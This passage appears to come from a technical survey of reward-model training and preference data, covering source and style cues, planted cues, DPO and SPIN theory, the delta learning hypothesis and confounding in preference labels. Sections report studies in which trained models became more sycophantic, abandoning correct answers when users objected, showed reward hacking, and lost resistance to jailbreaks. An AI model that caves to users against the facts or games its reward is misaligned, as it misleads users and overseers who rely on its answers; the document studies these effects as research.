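Across the counterfactual pairs, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward model tended to prefer responses with more of these features, while people tended to slightly prefer responses with less of them.

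### Changing who wrote the responses

A reward model that can only identify sources scores 50% on same-source pairs. Accuracy did drop on such pairs in PRISM, but a same-source test can overrate a reward model that relies heavily on style. In the earlier example, the best scores gave 2.23 points for bullets and 0.65 for correctness. Suppose each test pair has one right and one wrong answer, both written by the strong model, which uses bullets 80% of the time. A reward model with these scores prefers the wrong answer only when that answer has bullets and the right one doesn't, which happens in 16% of pairs. It therefore scores 84%, even though it values bullets more than three times as highly as correctness. A good result on same-source pairs shows that the reward model has learned something besides source identity, but the tester still has to examine the pairs in which format and correctness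 conflict.

Another option is to leave some sources out of training and test on their responses. A reward model that had memorised the habits of particular models should lose accuracy, while one that judged answers should keep most of it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* covers a broader version of this experiment, in which reward models trained on one dataset face another. The paper is mainly about weak-to-strong training, where a small reward model supplies the labels for a larger one. For the question of source cues, the more useful results are those from large reward models trained on each dataset's own labels. The table gives their accuracy in percent for models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

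| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The columns are more informative than the rows because each column compares reward models on the same pairs. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3, but even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. The loss from changing datasets is therefore about 12 points. Across all the combinations in the study, including a second family of models and three datasets about harmlessness, the average loss is 5.2 points. Using labels from a small reward model adds between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on the training method.

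None of this loss can be attributed to the source, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and labelling rules, as the paper acknowledges. Chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People judged the responses in both datasets, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Even a reward model that had perfectly learned one group's preferences would lose accuracy on a group with different preferences.

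A cleaner experiment would keep the prompts and annotators the same and change only which models write the responses. A tester could train one reward model on pairs from eight models and another on an equal number of pairs from those eight plus two more. Both would rank the same test pairs, written by the two added models. Any advantage for the second reward model would come from familiarity with those two models' writing. That advantage might not be due to style, because seeing a model's typical mistakes in training makes them easier to spot. The test would also miss habits that all ten models share.

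### Planting a cue in the training data

A tester who plants a cue in the data knows how much a reward model ought to rely on it, which nobody knows for cues in natural data. *RRM* (2024), which presents a method for training more robust reward models, added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. It then sampled several responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9B-IT, added the same words to between 5% and 50% of them, and had the reward models pick the best. An ordinary reward model was less robust to the planted words than one trained with the paper's method.

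When planted this way, the cue is missing from most pairs, so looking for it gives only 55% accuracy over the whole dataset. Where it does occur, it always marks the chosen response, so no finite bonus for it is correct.

Adding the words to some of the rejected responses as well gives the experiment a proper yardstick. If a share $p_c$ of chosen and a share $p_r$ of rejected responses receive them at random after the labelling, the best scores include a bonus of exactly

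$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_r} - \log\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_r}$$

for having the words. With shares of 10% and 5%, the bonus is 0.75 points. The tester can add the words to a fresh set of responses and measure how much their scores change. A bonus near 0.75 would mean that the reward model had learned the cue at its true strength, and a much larger one would point to something in the network or the training that exaggerates easy cues.

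Mao and colleagues planted a length cue by selecting pairs instead of editing them. They drew pairs from a collection of Reddit preferences so that the longer response was the chosen one in 80% of them. During ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the prompt-free gap grew quickly on those pairs and shrank on the other 20%, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. The model's accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Length alone doesn't explain this low accuracy, because the same kind of model reached only 52.0% when trained on the original data for another of their experiments. Selecting pairs also isolates length less well than editing them, since longer Reddit answers may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

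Another experiment changed the training data to encourage the reward model to use the prompt. For half of the pairs, it added a copy with the label reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. If people had preferred the longer response, the instruction asked for a response as short as possible. If they had preferred the shorter one, it asked for a response as long as possible. A reward model could fit both the original and the copy by using the instruction. But ordinary training produced a strong preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected, and accuracy on RewardBench fell from 52.0% to 46.4%.

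A tester can also build training data in which the labels depend only on the source. For example, the tester could collect two models' answers to school maths problems, keep only the pairs in which both answers are correct, and label model A's answer as chosen every time. A reward model that responded only to correctness would score 50% on held-out pairs. If a reward model trained on this data scored 90%, traces of the source would be enough to explain that accuracy. Assigning the labels at random should bring the score back to 50%, and if it doesn't, the test is leaking information about the labels.

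Two right answers may still differ in clarity, so people who don't know which model wrote each answer should confirm that neither set is better. An ordinary reward model is also trained on pairs in which only one answer is right, so it may have learned to check answers as well as to recognise model A. The 90% therefore would not measure how much of an ordinary reward model's accuracy comes from style.

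### Mistakes in the test itself

Ordinary mistakes in method can also make a test built on pairs produce a wrong figure. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes three such mistakes in its own earlier work. The study trains small classifiers on the internal states of a frozen language model to predict which of two replies people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its first version reported accuracies of 95.2% for one classifier and 84.5% for another. The current version withdraws both figures and replaces them with 64.7% and 61.5%.

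The classifier's 95.2% score came from always showing the preferred reply first. In a rerun, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second, so it had mostly learned to pick whichever reply came first. Let $s(a,b)$ be its score in favour of $a$ when $a$ is shown before $b$. For a preferred reply $c$ and a rejected reply $r$, Kirin now counts a pair as correct only if $s(c,r) - s(r,c)$ is positive, which cancels any constant bonus for the first position. A language model that compares two responses can make this error, unlike a standard reward model, which scores each response alone.

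The 84.5% came from a leak between the training and test sets. Each pair supplied two examples, the difference between its internal states and the negative of that difference, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting by pair prevents this. In counterfactual tests, all the rewrites of one response should likewise go on the same side of the split.

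The remaining error lowered the accuracy. The software shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, but the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply. In total, 649 of 8,000 test pairs were identical, either from the start or after shortening, and Kirin's second version counted every one as a mistake. Restoring the ends and giving ties half credit raises that version's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

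A reward model that ranked responses only by source would pass all three checks, because its rankings wouldn't depend on the order, would carry over to new pairs and would need the full text. Kirin separately compared the classifiers with simple rules. One rule, picking the longer reply, was right 51.8% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the 61.5%, but other cues could.

The table matches each test to an explanation that a clear result would rule out and to one that it would leave open.

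| Test and result | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking reverses when a similar prompt has a different right answer | The reward model ignores the prompt | It reads the prompt and also rewards a source's style |
| Adding one feature, with double rewriting, doesn't change the score | The reward model rewards that feature in such responses | It rewards other features of the source |
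| People reject the version that scores higher | The reward model is only following what these people want | The feature comes from the sources, the original annotators or the base model |
| Accuracy is well above 50% on same-source pairs that differ in correctness | The reward model only identifies sources | It values style more than correctness |
| Accuracy is equally high whether or not training included the test pairs' sources | The accuracy depends on knowing those particular models | It depends on habits that many models share |
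| A planted cue earns no more than its calculated bonus | Training exaggerates that cue | It exaggerates natural cues |
| Accuracy stays near 50% on equally good responses from two sources with source-set labels | The reward model can easily learn to tell these sources apart | It could do so with more data or a larger network |
| Accuracy holds in both orders, with a split by pair and complete texts | Position, leakage or truncation produced the result | The reward model relies on a source cue |

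## What happens to a language model trained on such labels

A language model trained on labels set by each response's source can copy the strong source or exaggerate that source's habits far beyond anything in the data. The outcome depends on the reference model and on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

### Reweighting the reference model

For one prompt $x$, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and let $Z(x)$ be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. Then $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)\,Z(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and substituting this into the objective gives

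$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The expectation on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. With source-set labels, the best reward is the log density ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term disappears into the constant, which leaves the same formula as for DPO:

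$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model is the weak model that wrote the rejected responses, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}} = q$. At β = 1, $q$ cancels and the result is $p$. The trained model then imitates the strong model exactly, including its mistakes. A smaller β exaggerates every difference between the strong and weak models. At β = 0.5, for example, the result is proportional to $p^2/q$.

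In the earlier example, the strong model used bullets in 80% of its responses and was right 70% of the time, compared with 30% and 55% for the weak model. Training the weak model at β = 0.5 gives bullets a weight of $0.8^2/0.3 \approx 2.13$ and plain text a weight of $0.2^2/0.7 \approx 0.06$, so the share of responses with bullets rises from 30% to about 97%. By the same calculation, the share of correct answers rises from 55% to about 82%. In theory, then, the trained model is more accurate than either source, and the extra bullets don't reduce its accuracy.

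A real model may change its format much more readily than its correctness, because it can use bullets on almost any prompt but may have little chance of answering some questions correctly. The calculation assumed that the weak model had a 55% chance of being right on every question, but its average may instead combine questions it nearly always gets right with questions it nearly always gets wrong. At β = 0.5, the reward for correctness multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 3.6. This raises a 50% chance of a right answer to 78%, but a 1% chance only to about 4%.

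Bullets also look alike in every pair, so thousands of pairs push the network in the same direction, while training on a correct solution to one algebra problem may do little to help the model solve the next. Training usually stops well before the optimum, and at that point the format of the model's responses will probably have changed more than their correctness.

### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen et al., 2024) proposed SPIN, a method that deliberately learns where a response came from. It takes the chosen responses from an existing fine-tuning dataset and the rejected ones from the model in training, without anyone comparing the two. SPIN uses the same logistic loss as DPO, with the current model as the reference, so the reference model also generates the rejected responses.

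After each round, the improved model generates a new set of rejected responses and training starts again. At β = 1, a single round would ideally make the model match the dataset's distribution. In practice one round falls short, and further rounds are meant to close the gap. Once the model's text is indistinguishable from the dataset's, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the model has nothing more to learn from the comparison.

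The method was meant to teach the model to write like humans by copying everything that distinguishes their writing from its own. That is reasonable if a dataset's human authors write well, though the model also learns their formatting and errors along with their knowledge. But the main experiment took its chosen responses from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models, so the model was learning to write like another chatbot.

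### The delta learning hypothesis

A student that is already better than both sources can also improve. If the student in the bullet example starts out right 80% of the time and trains at β = 1, its accuracy rises to about 88%, even though the strong source is right only 70% of the time. Imitating the strong source would have lowered the student's accuracy to 70%.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng and colleagues, makes a similar claim about real language models. It holds that some natural preference pairs have chosen responses too weak to help a model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce them. The paper claims that training the model to prefer these responses to worse ones still improves it beyond the quality of the chosen responses.

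The first controlled experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average was 6.1, close to the original 5.9. The experiment supports the hypothesis and shows how far DPO can exaggerate a formatting cue, since no response in the training pairs had more than three headings.

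The large-scale test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. It averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Preference training with responses from Qwen 2.5 3B labelled as better than those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o judged responses from much larger models, raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, well below the model trained on its responses.

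Geng and colleagues also trained a student model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap in judged quality between the paired models widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse. In both cases, the student became less likely to produce the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

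They prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher align with the true rule, as the cosine of the angle between their parameters and the true ones. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their normalised parameters that are unrelated to the true rule, in other words their errors. Training helps if

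$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle > 0.$$

The first term is the benefit from the gap between the teachers. The second is harmful when the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. If the teachers' errors are random, the second term is nearly always tiny in a model with many parameters. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once it has more than 2,000 parameters.

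The weak point is the assumption that noise in the labels is random. Two language models from one family share much of their training data, and their differences in style recur in every pair of responses. Curci and colleagues therefore argue that the noise can be systematic instead of averaging out.

Developers have nevertheless used the method. *Olmo 3* reports that each stage of training its reasoning model brought gains, and that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter non-reasoning model combined 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and 10,000 longer conversations.

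### Traits that spread without appearing in the data

Training on that mixture unintentionally made the model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object, for instance by claiming that a textbook gave a different answer. The model abandoned its correct answer in about 12% of cases before DPO and in 32% afterwards.

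Most of the increase came from the source-set half of the data. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. Reversing the source-set labels, so that the small model always won, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so the student moved in the direction the density ratio predicts.

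Blank and colleagues then trained students on data from 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophancy explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. Blank and colleagues use this log ratio as a rough substitute for the log density ratio, which is defined on whole responses rather than a single habit. Larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio also tracks the difference in size, and the correlation can't separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size. Reversing the labels doesn't separate them either, because it also reverses every other difference between the teachers.

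The training pairs contain hardly any sign of the trait. An automated judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses. When only one response endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of those pairs, so the visible examples discourage the trait. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. If so, a developer could read many of the pairs without finding anything to remove.

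Training on such labels may affect safety in a similar way. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, their best pair lowered the student's average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest this happened because the 3B teacher is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. The judged Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, so most of the drop may have another cause.

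### One pair of models against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues tested how well the delta learning hypothesis holds across model families. They started from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced every response with one from a fixed pair of models, and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Each student trained for 1,000 steps on 128 pairs at a time.

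With Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, the judged data improved all six students by 0.5 to 3.8 points on average across seven benchmarks. The single-pair data made three of them worse, with changes ranging from −3.0 to +1.6 points.

The students might have done badly because the prompts were not designed for them, so Curci and colleagues repeated the comparison with OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was made for. It initially averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training on the judged data raised that average by 4.80 points, while five single pairs changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean of −0.14. Sampling error in such an average is roughly 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

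The researchers attribute the poor results to reward hacking, meaning that the policy gets better at separating chosen from rejected responses without getting better at the benchmarks. During training, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward favoured the chosen response was about 27% higher for the single pairs than for the other kind of data. On school maths, the style-only classifiers had AUROCs of 83% and 100%, so formatting alone could account for much of this separation. The 83% came from a pair of OLMo 2 models whose responses were about equally long but whose students still did badly, so length was not the only possible shortcut.

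These findings fit the explanation, but no experiment retrained the model with the style differences removed. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. Instead, they tested whether more sources would help. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, drew each pair from two different tiers, and always chose the response from the higher tier. The table gives the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

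| Student | Judged pool | Single pairs (mean of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four students did better with nine models than with single pairs, though none did as well as with the judged data. Most of the gain came from IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions, where Qwen1.5-4B-Chat improved by 9.11 points. On the other six benchmarks, two students did slightly better and two did worse, and the average for all four fell slightly.

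The result is also weak evidence about source cues. Because a higher tier always beat a lower one, anyone who could recognise the two sources could still predict every label. The larger pool made the cue harder to learn, because middle-tier models were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, but it didn't make the cue less reliable. Curci and colleagues had also used IFEval scores to define the tiers, so the chosen models were much better than the rejected ones at the skill that improved most. The gain could have come from a larger gap in quality just as easily as from greater variety.

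### Why the two sets of results disagree

The results differ most sharply between two students from the same family. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It gained 5.0 points, compared with 4.8 from the model's own judged dataset. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version and also found a 4.8-point gain from judged data, but no average gain from single model pairs. The two studies used different student sizes, benchmarks and training settings, and Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best before.

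The choice of model pair could matter a good deal. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs that Curci and colleagues used, the larger model usually wrote the longer response. In the Qwen 2.5 pair, the chosen responses were shorter, averaging 709 tokens against 777 for the rejected ones, possibly because the small model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition is useful for a student, even though the difference is easy to detect. However, the OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, and their chosen responses did not tend to be longer.

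Most of the students in the second study were finished chat models, which may have less to gain from weak pairs. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on weak responses from UltraFeedback, its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.5. But OLMo2-1B-SFT had not been through preference training, so this explanation can't account for its result.

The learning rates, which set the size of each training step, also differed. Curci and colleagues found that rates suitable for the judged data often damaged students trained on single pairs, so they extended the search to much lower rates for most of the single-pair runs to make the comparison fairer. As a result, some of the near-zero changes may come from models whose weights had barely changed. The need for such small steps still suggests that something in the single-pair data was harmful.

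The main comparison changed both the responses and the rule for labelling them, so it can't show whether the single pairs did badly because of their sources or because nobody had judged the responses. Geng and colleagues separated the two for their own best pair by having GPT-4o relabel the same responses. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ones in 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave a benchmark average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. If a source cue had been doing serious damage, changing the labels on nearly 20% of pairs should have reduced that damage, but the benchmark average did not improve.

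Model size is a better guide to response quality on some tasks than on others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with known answers for the roughly one in five pairs of responses that exact answer matching could tell apart. The labels were right in 84.5–89.1% of these pairs on tasks for AI agents, but in about 66% on reasoning tasks. Using one pair of search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered the student's score by 1.3 points. A single pair of models can therefore fail because the labels are wrong, even when style plays no part.

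In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found support for delta learning in reasoning models. They kept a 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected source and made the chosen source progressively stronger. Results on maths, the subject of the training data, barely changed, but results on science and coding improved steadily. A wider gap between the sources usually makes them easier to tell apart, so a strong source cue evidently doesn't prevent useful learning.

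Lee and colleagues' other main experiment makes small gains harder to interpret. They took all the responses from one model and built pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. The student started at about 71.1% on maths and ended between 71.9% and 73.0%, and it improved even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues infer that the student learned from the quality of the reasoning. But they didn't select the wrong answers for better reasoning, so some of the gain may come from DPO training regardless of the labels. A study that reports a gain of a point or two from any kind of pair therefore needs a control with reversed labels. Geng and colleagues ran one in a smaller experiment, and reversing the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

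Researchers also disagree about which side of the pair matters. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, emphasise the chosen responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, report that chosen quality often matters more than contrast. Curci and colleagues note that this conflicts with the claim that a student can learn from chosen responses no better than its own. The conflict is partly one of degree, because Geng and colleagues also found that gains were smaller when the chosen source was much weaker than the student, and that raising the quality of chosen responses above the student's own level added little.

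Cai and colleagues kept the chosen responses to coding problems fixed and varied which model wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, and each passed its tests, while every rejected response failed at least one. Students with 7 to 72 billion parameters learned more when a smaller model wrote the rejected code than when the student or its original version did. This is evidence against SPIN's use of the model's own text as the rejected response. A 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the rejected code came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a model the student's own size.

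Cai and colleagues assigned rejected code to the wrong prompts and shuffled its tokens, and it still helped more than gibberish of the same length. At least part of the benefit therefore came from general differences between the chosen and rejected responses, not from specific mistakes. Such differences can be useful, and Curci and colleagues have not shown that these differences caused the poor results in their own experiments. A more direct test would be to rewrite both responses in each of their pairs into the same format, retrain and see whether the benchmark scores recover.

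### Very high training accuracy

A DPO run usually reports reward accuracy, the pairwise accuracy of the implicit reward on the training pairs. An unusually high value is a warning sign because real judgements of quality are noisy. In the earlier example, the judge who cared only about correctness chose at random in the 52% of pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, and picked the right answer in 90% of the other 48%. Even a perfect answer checker would therefore match only about 69% of those labels (half of the 52% plus nine tenths of the 48%). Labels set by source don't have this randomness, so a model that recognises the sources can approach 100%.

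A reward model can also reach high accuracy without learning where responses came from. In Cai and colleagues' coding data, a model that could only tell working code from broken code would rank every pair correctly. A wide gap in quality makes pairs easier to rank, and repeated passes over the same data let a model memorise labels. Curci and colleagues treat the quality gap as fixed in their comparison because the prompts were the same. But different models wrote the responses, so the gap could differ too, and part of the 27% may come from the lower ceiling on judged labels.

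An independent judge's agreement with the labels gives a rough estimate of how accurate a model could be by judging quality alone. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. If GPT-4o were always right, a model that scored 95% on new pairs from those sources would have to be using something besides quality. But GPT-4o would show the same agreement if the 3B model's response were better in 95% of pairs and GPT-4o made random mistakes in 16%. We therefore have more reason to suspect that a model uses something besides quality when several judges agree that the labels are often wrong and the model still reproduces them on new pairs.

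When Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of the source-set pairs, reward accuracy and the tendency to give in to the user both grew with the number of pairs, along closely matching curves. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't show what else the model is learning.

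## When preference and artefact cannot be told apart

If source A wrote the better response in every preference pair, a reward for quality and a reward for A's style fit the labels equally well. No analysis of those pairs can show which the reward model has learned, or which it should learn.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Sorting the responses by quality and source leaves half of the table empty:

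| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Better response | One response from every pair | None |
| Worse response | None | The other response from every pair |

Suppose A's response is the better one in every pair, and a reward model gives $a$ points for being better and $b$ points for coming from A. A's response then scores $a + b$ points higher, and the loss depends only on that sum. If a judge prefers A's response 90% of the time, the best sum is 2.20. The reward model can reach it with $a = 2.20$ and $b = 0$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 2.20$, or with $a = -1$ and $b = 3.20$, which penalises quality. All of these make the same predictions on held-out pairs of the same kind. More such pairs don't determine how the sum is split, which depends on the network and the training method.

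Pairs that use the empty cells break the tie:

| Pair | Lead of the first response |
|---|---|
| Better response from A, worse from B | $a + b$ |
| Better response from B, worse from A | $a - b$ |
| Better and worse response, both from A | $a$ |
| Equally good responses, one from A and one from B | $b$ |

The first row and any one of the last three together determine both $a$ and $b$. If the judge prefers the better response in 90% of the original pairs but in only 60% of those where B wrote it, the leads are 2.20 and 0.41. This makes $a$ about 1.30 and $b$ about 0.90, so the judge favors both quality and A's style.

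Someone has to label the new pairs by judging which response is better, without relying on who wrote it. This is easy for arithmetic problems but hard for essays. If a fixed rule still marks A's response as chosen when B's is better, the extra pairs will teach the reward model to follow the source.

If B almost never writes the better response, a tester can, for instance, have B rewrite A's better responses in its own style. This supplies the missing counterfactual pairs in which B's response is better, as long as the rewriting preserves the quality.

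The remaining option is to add an assumption from outside the data. Assuming that bold type should never matter, for example, sets its bonus to zero. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes tests that change a property "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" and check whether the prediction stays the same. The causal graph behind *RRM* includes a broader assumption of this kind, that features of a response are spurious if they don't depend on the prompt. A reward model trained on that assumption may stop rewarding fluency as well as bullet points, much as the penalty in the EmoPrefer audit may have removed signs of quality along with style.

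### How many pairs it takes

Suppose a tester collects same-source pairs that differ in quality. A reward model that only recognises sources would agree with the judge on 50% of them. To find out whether a reward model does better, the tester can use the standard test for a proportion, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, apply to single words in language datasets. With $n$ pairs and an observed agreement of $\hat{p}$, the test statistic is

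$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}}.$$

A two-sided test at 5% significance reports a difference when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. For 80% power, meaning that the test detects a true agreement of 60% four times out of five, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

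independent pairs. Detecting 55% takes about 780, while 47 are enough for 70%. Errors in the judge's labels raise these numbers. If one label in five is wrong at random, a reward model that picks the better response 60% of the time agrees with only 56% of the labels, and detecting that takes about 540 pairs.

Finding the pairs can take more work than labelling them. If B writes the better response for only 5% of prompts, a tester who needs 194 such pairs has to judge nearly 3,900 pairs. Several pairs from the same prompt or annotator also provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

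### Preference data as an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same difficulty using terms from medical trials. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Each annotator would give some label $L(x; y, y')$ to any prompt $x$ with any two responses $y$ and $y'$, but the dataset records only the labels for the texts that the annotator saw. A reward model has to predict the missing labels.

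They list assumptions under which the recorded labels are enough. One is consistency, which means that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to those texts. Another is unconfoundedness, which holds when nothing unrecorded influences both the texts an annotator sees and the label. The third, positivity, requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing. Together they imply

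$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x; y, y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, Y' = y'\big],$$

so the average label in the data equals the average label people would give if someone assigned them those texts.

No dataset contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the requirement to features instead. They assume that a limited set of latent features, such as correctness, tone and length, determines the reward. The data then need only cover every combination of these features. This condition is called overlap when it must hold within each group of users. If two features always occur together, the condition fails and their effects cannot be separated. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so the data may contain few that are both. Features of the prompt matter too, because the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story. Covering every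 combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With ten yes-or-no features, a response can take 1,024 forms and a pair of responses about a million, though a reward model needs far fewer examples if the features' effects simply add up.

Labels set by a response's source are confounded however varied the responses are. Labels from a judge who doesn't know who wrote each response avoid that confounding, but they can still suffer from poor overlap, which more varied pairs can fix.

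Kobalczyk and van der Schaar focus mainly on confounding by the user. Many companies collect preferences from people who type their own prompts and then pick a response. Medical experts, for example, ask technical questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon highly in medical answers for all users, because the data contain few judgments of such text by lay readers.

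The researchers examine overlap in the first of their two experiments. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers set each label by a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the differences on the two ratings were correlated to varying degrees. The table gives the reward models' accuracy in percent.

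| Correlation in training | New pairs with the same correlation | Pairs in which the two ratings favour different responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

Even with no correlation, accuracy is about five points lower on the pairs in the last column than on ordinary held-out pairs. Raising the correlation to 0.9 lowers it by a further seven points, but lowers accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs by less than two, so a developer would hardly notice the problem from the usual accuracy figure. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between the two ratings is 0.63. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the ratings conflict in half of all pairs at zero correlation, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. With unlimited data, a model could still separate the two features at any of these levels. Both features are real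 qualities, so the problem doesn't depend on one of them being an artefact.

The second experiment removes the overlap altogether. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, people with ordinary requests judged helpfulness, and people who tried to provoke harmful answers judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the opposite combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's goal. They told each reward model which goal applied and tested it on mismatched prompts. When prompts and goals were unrelated in training, a plain reward model scored 60.0%, and a version trained to discard information that revealed the annotator's goal scored 63.7%. With a 90% match in training, the scores were 55.9% and 58.9%. With a perfect match, they were 54.9% and 53.5%, so the second model did better only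 when its training data included some mismatched pairs.

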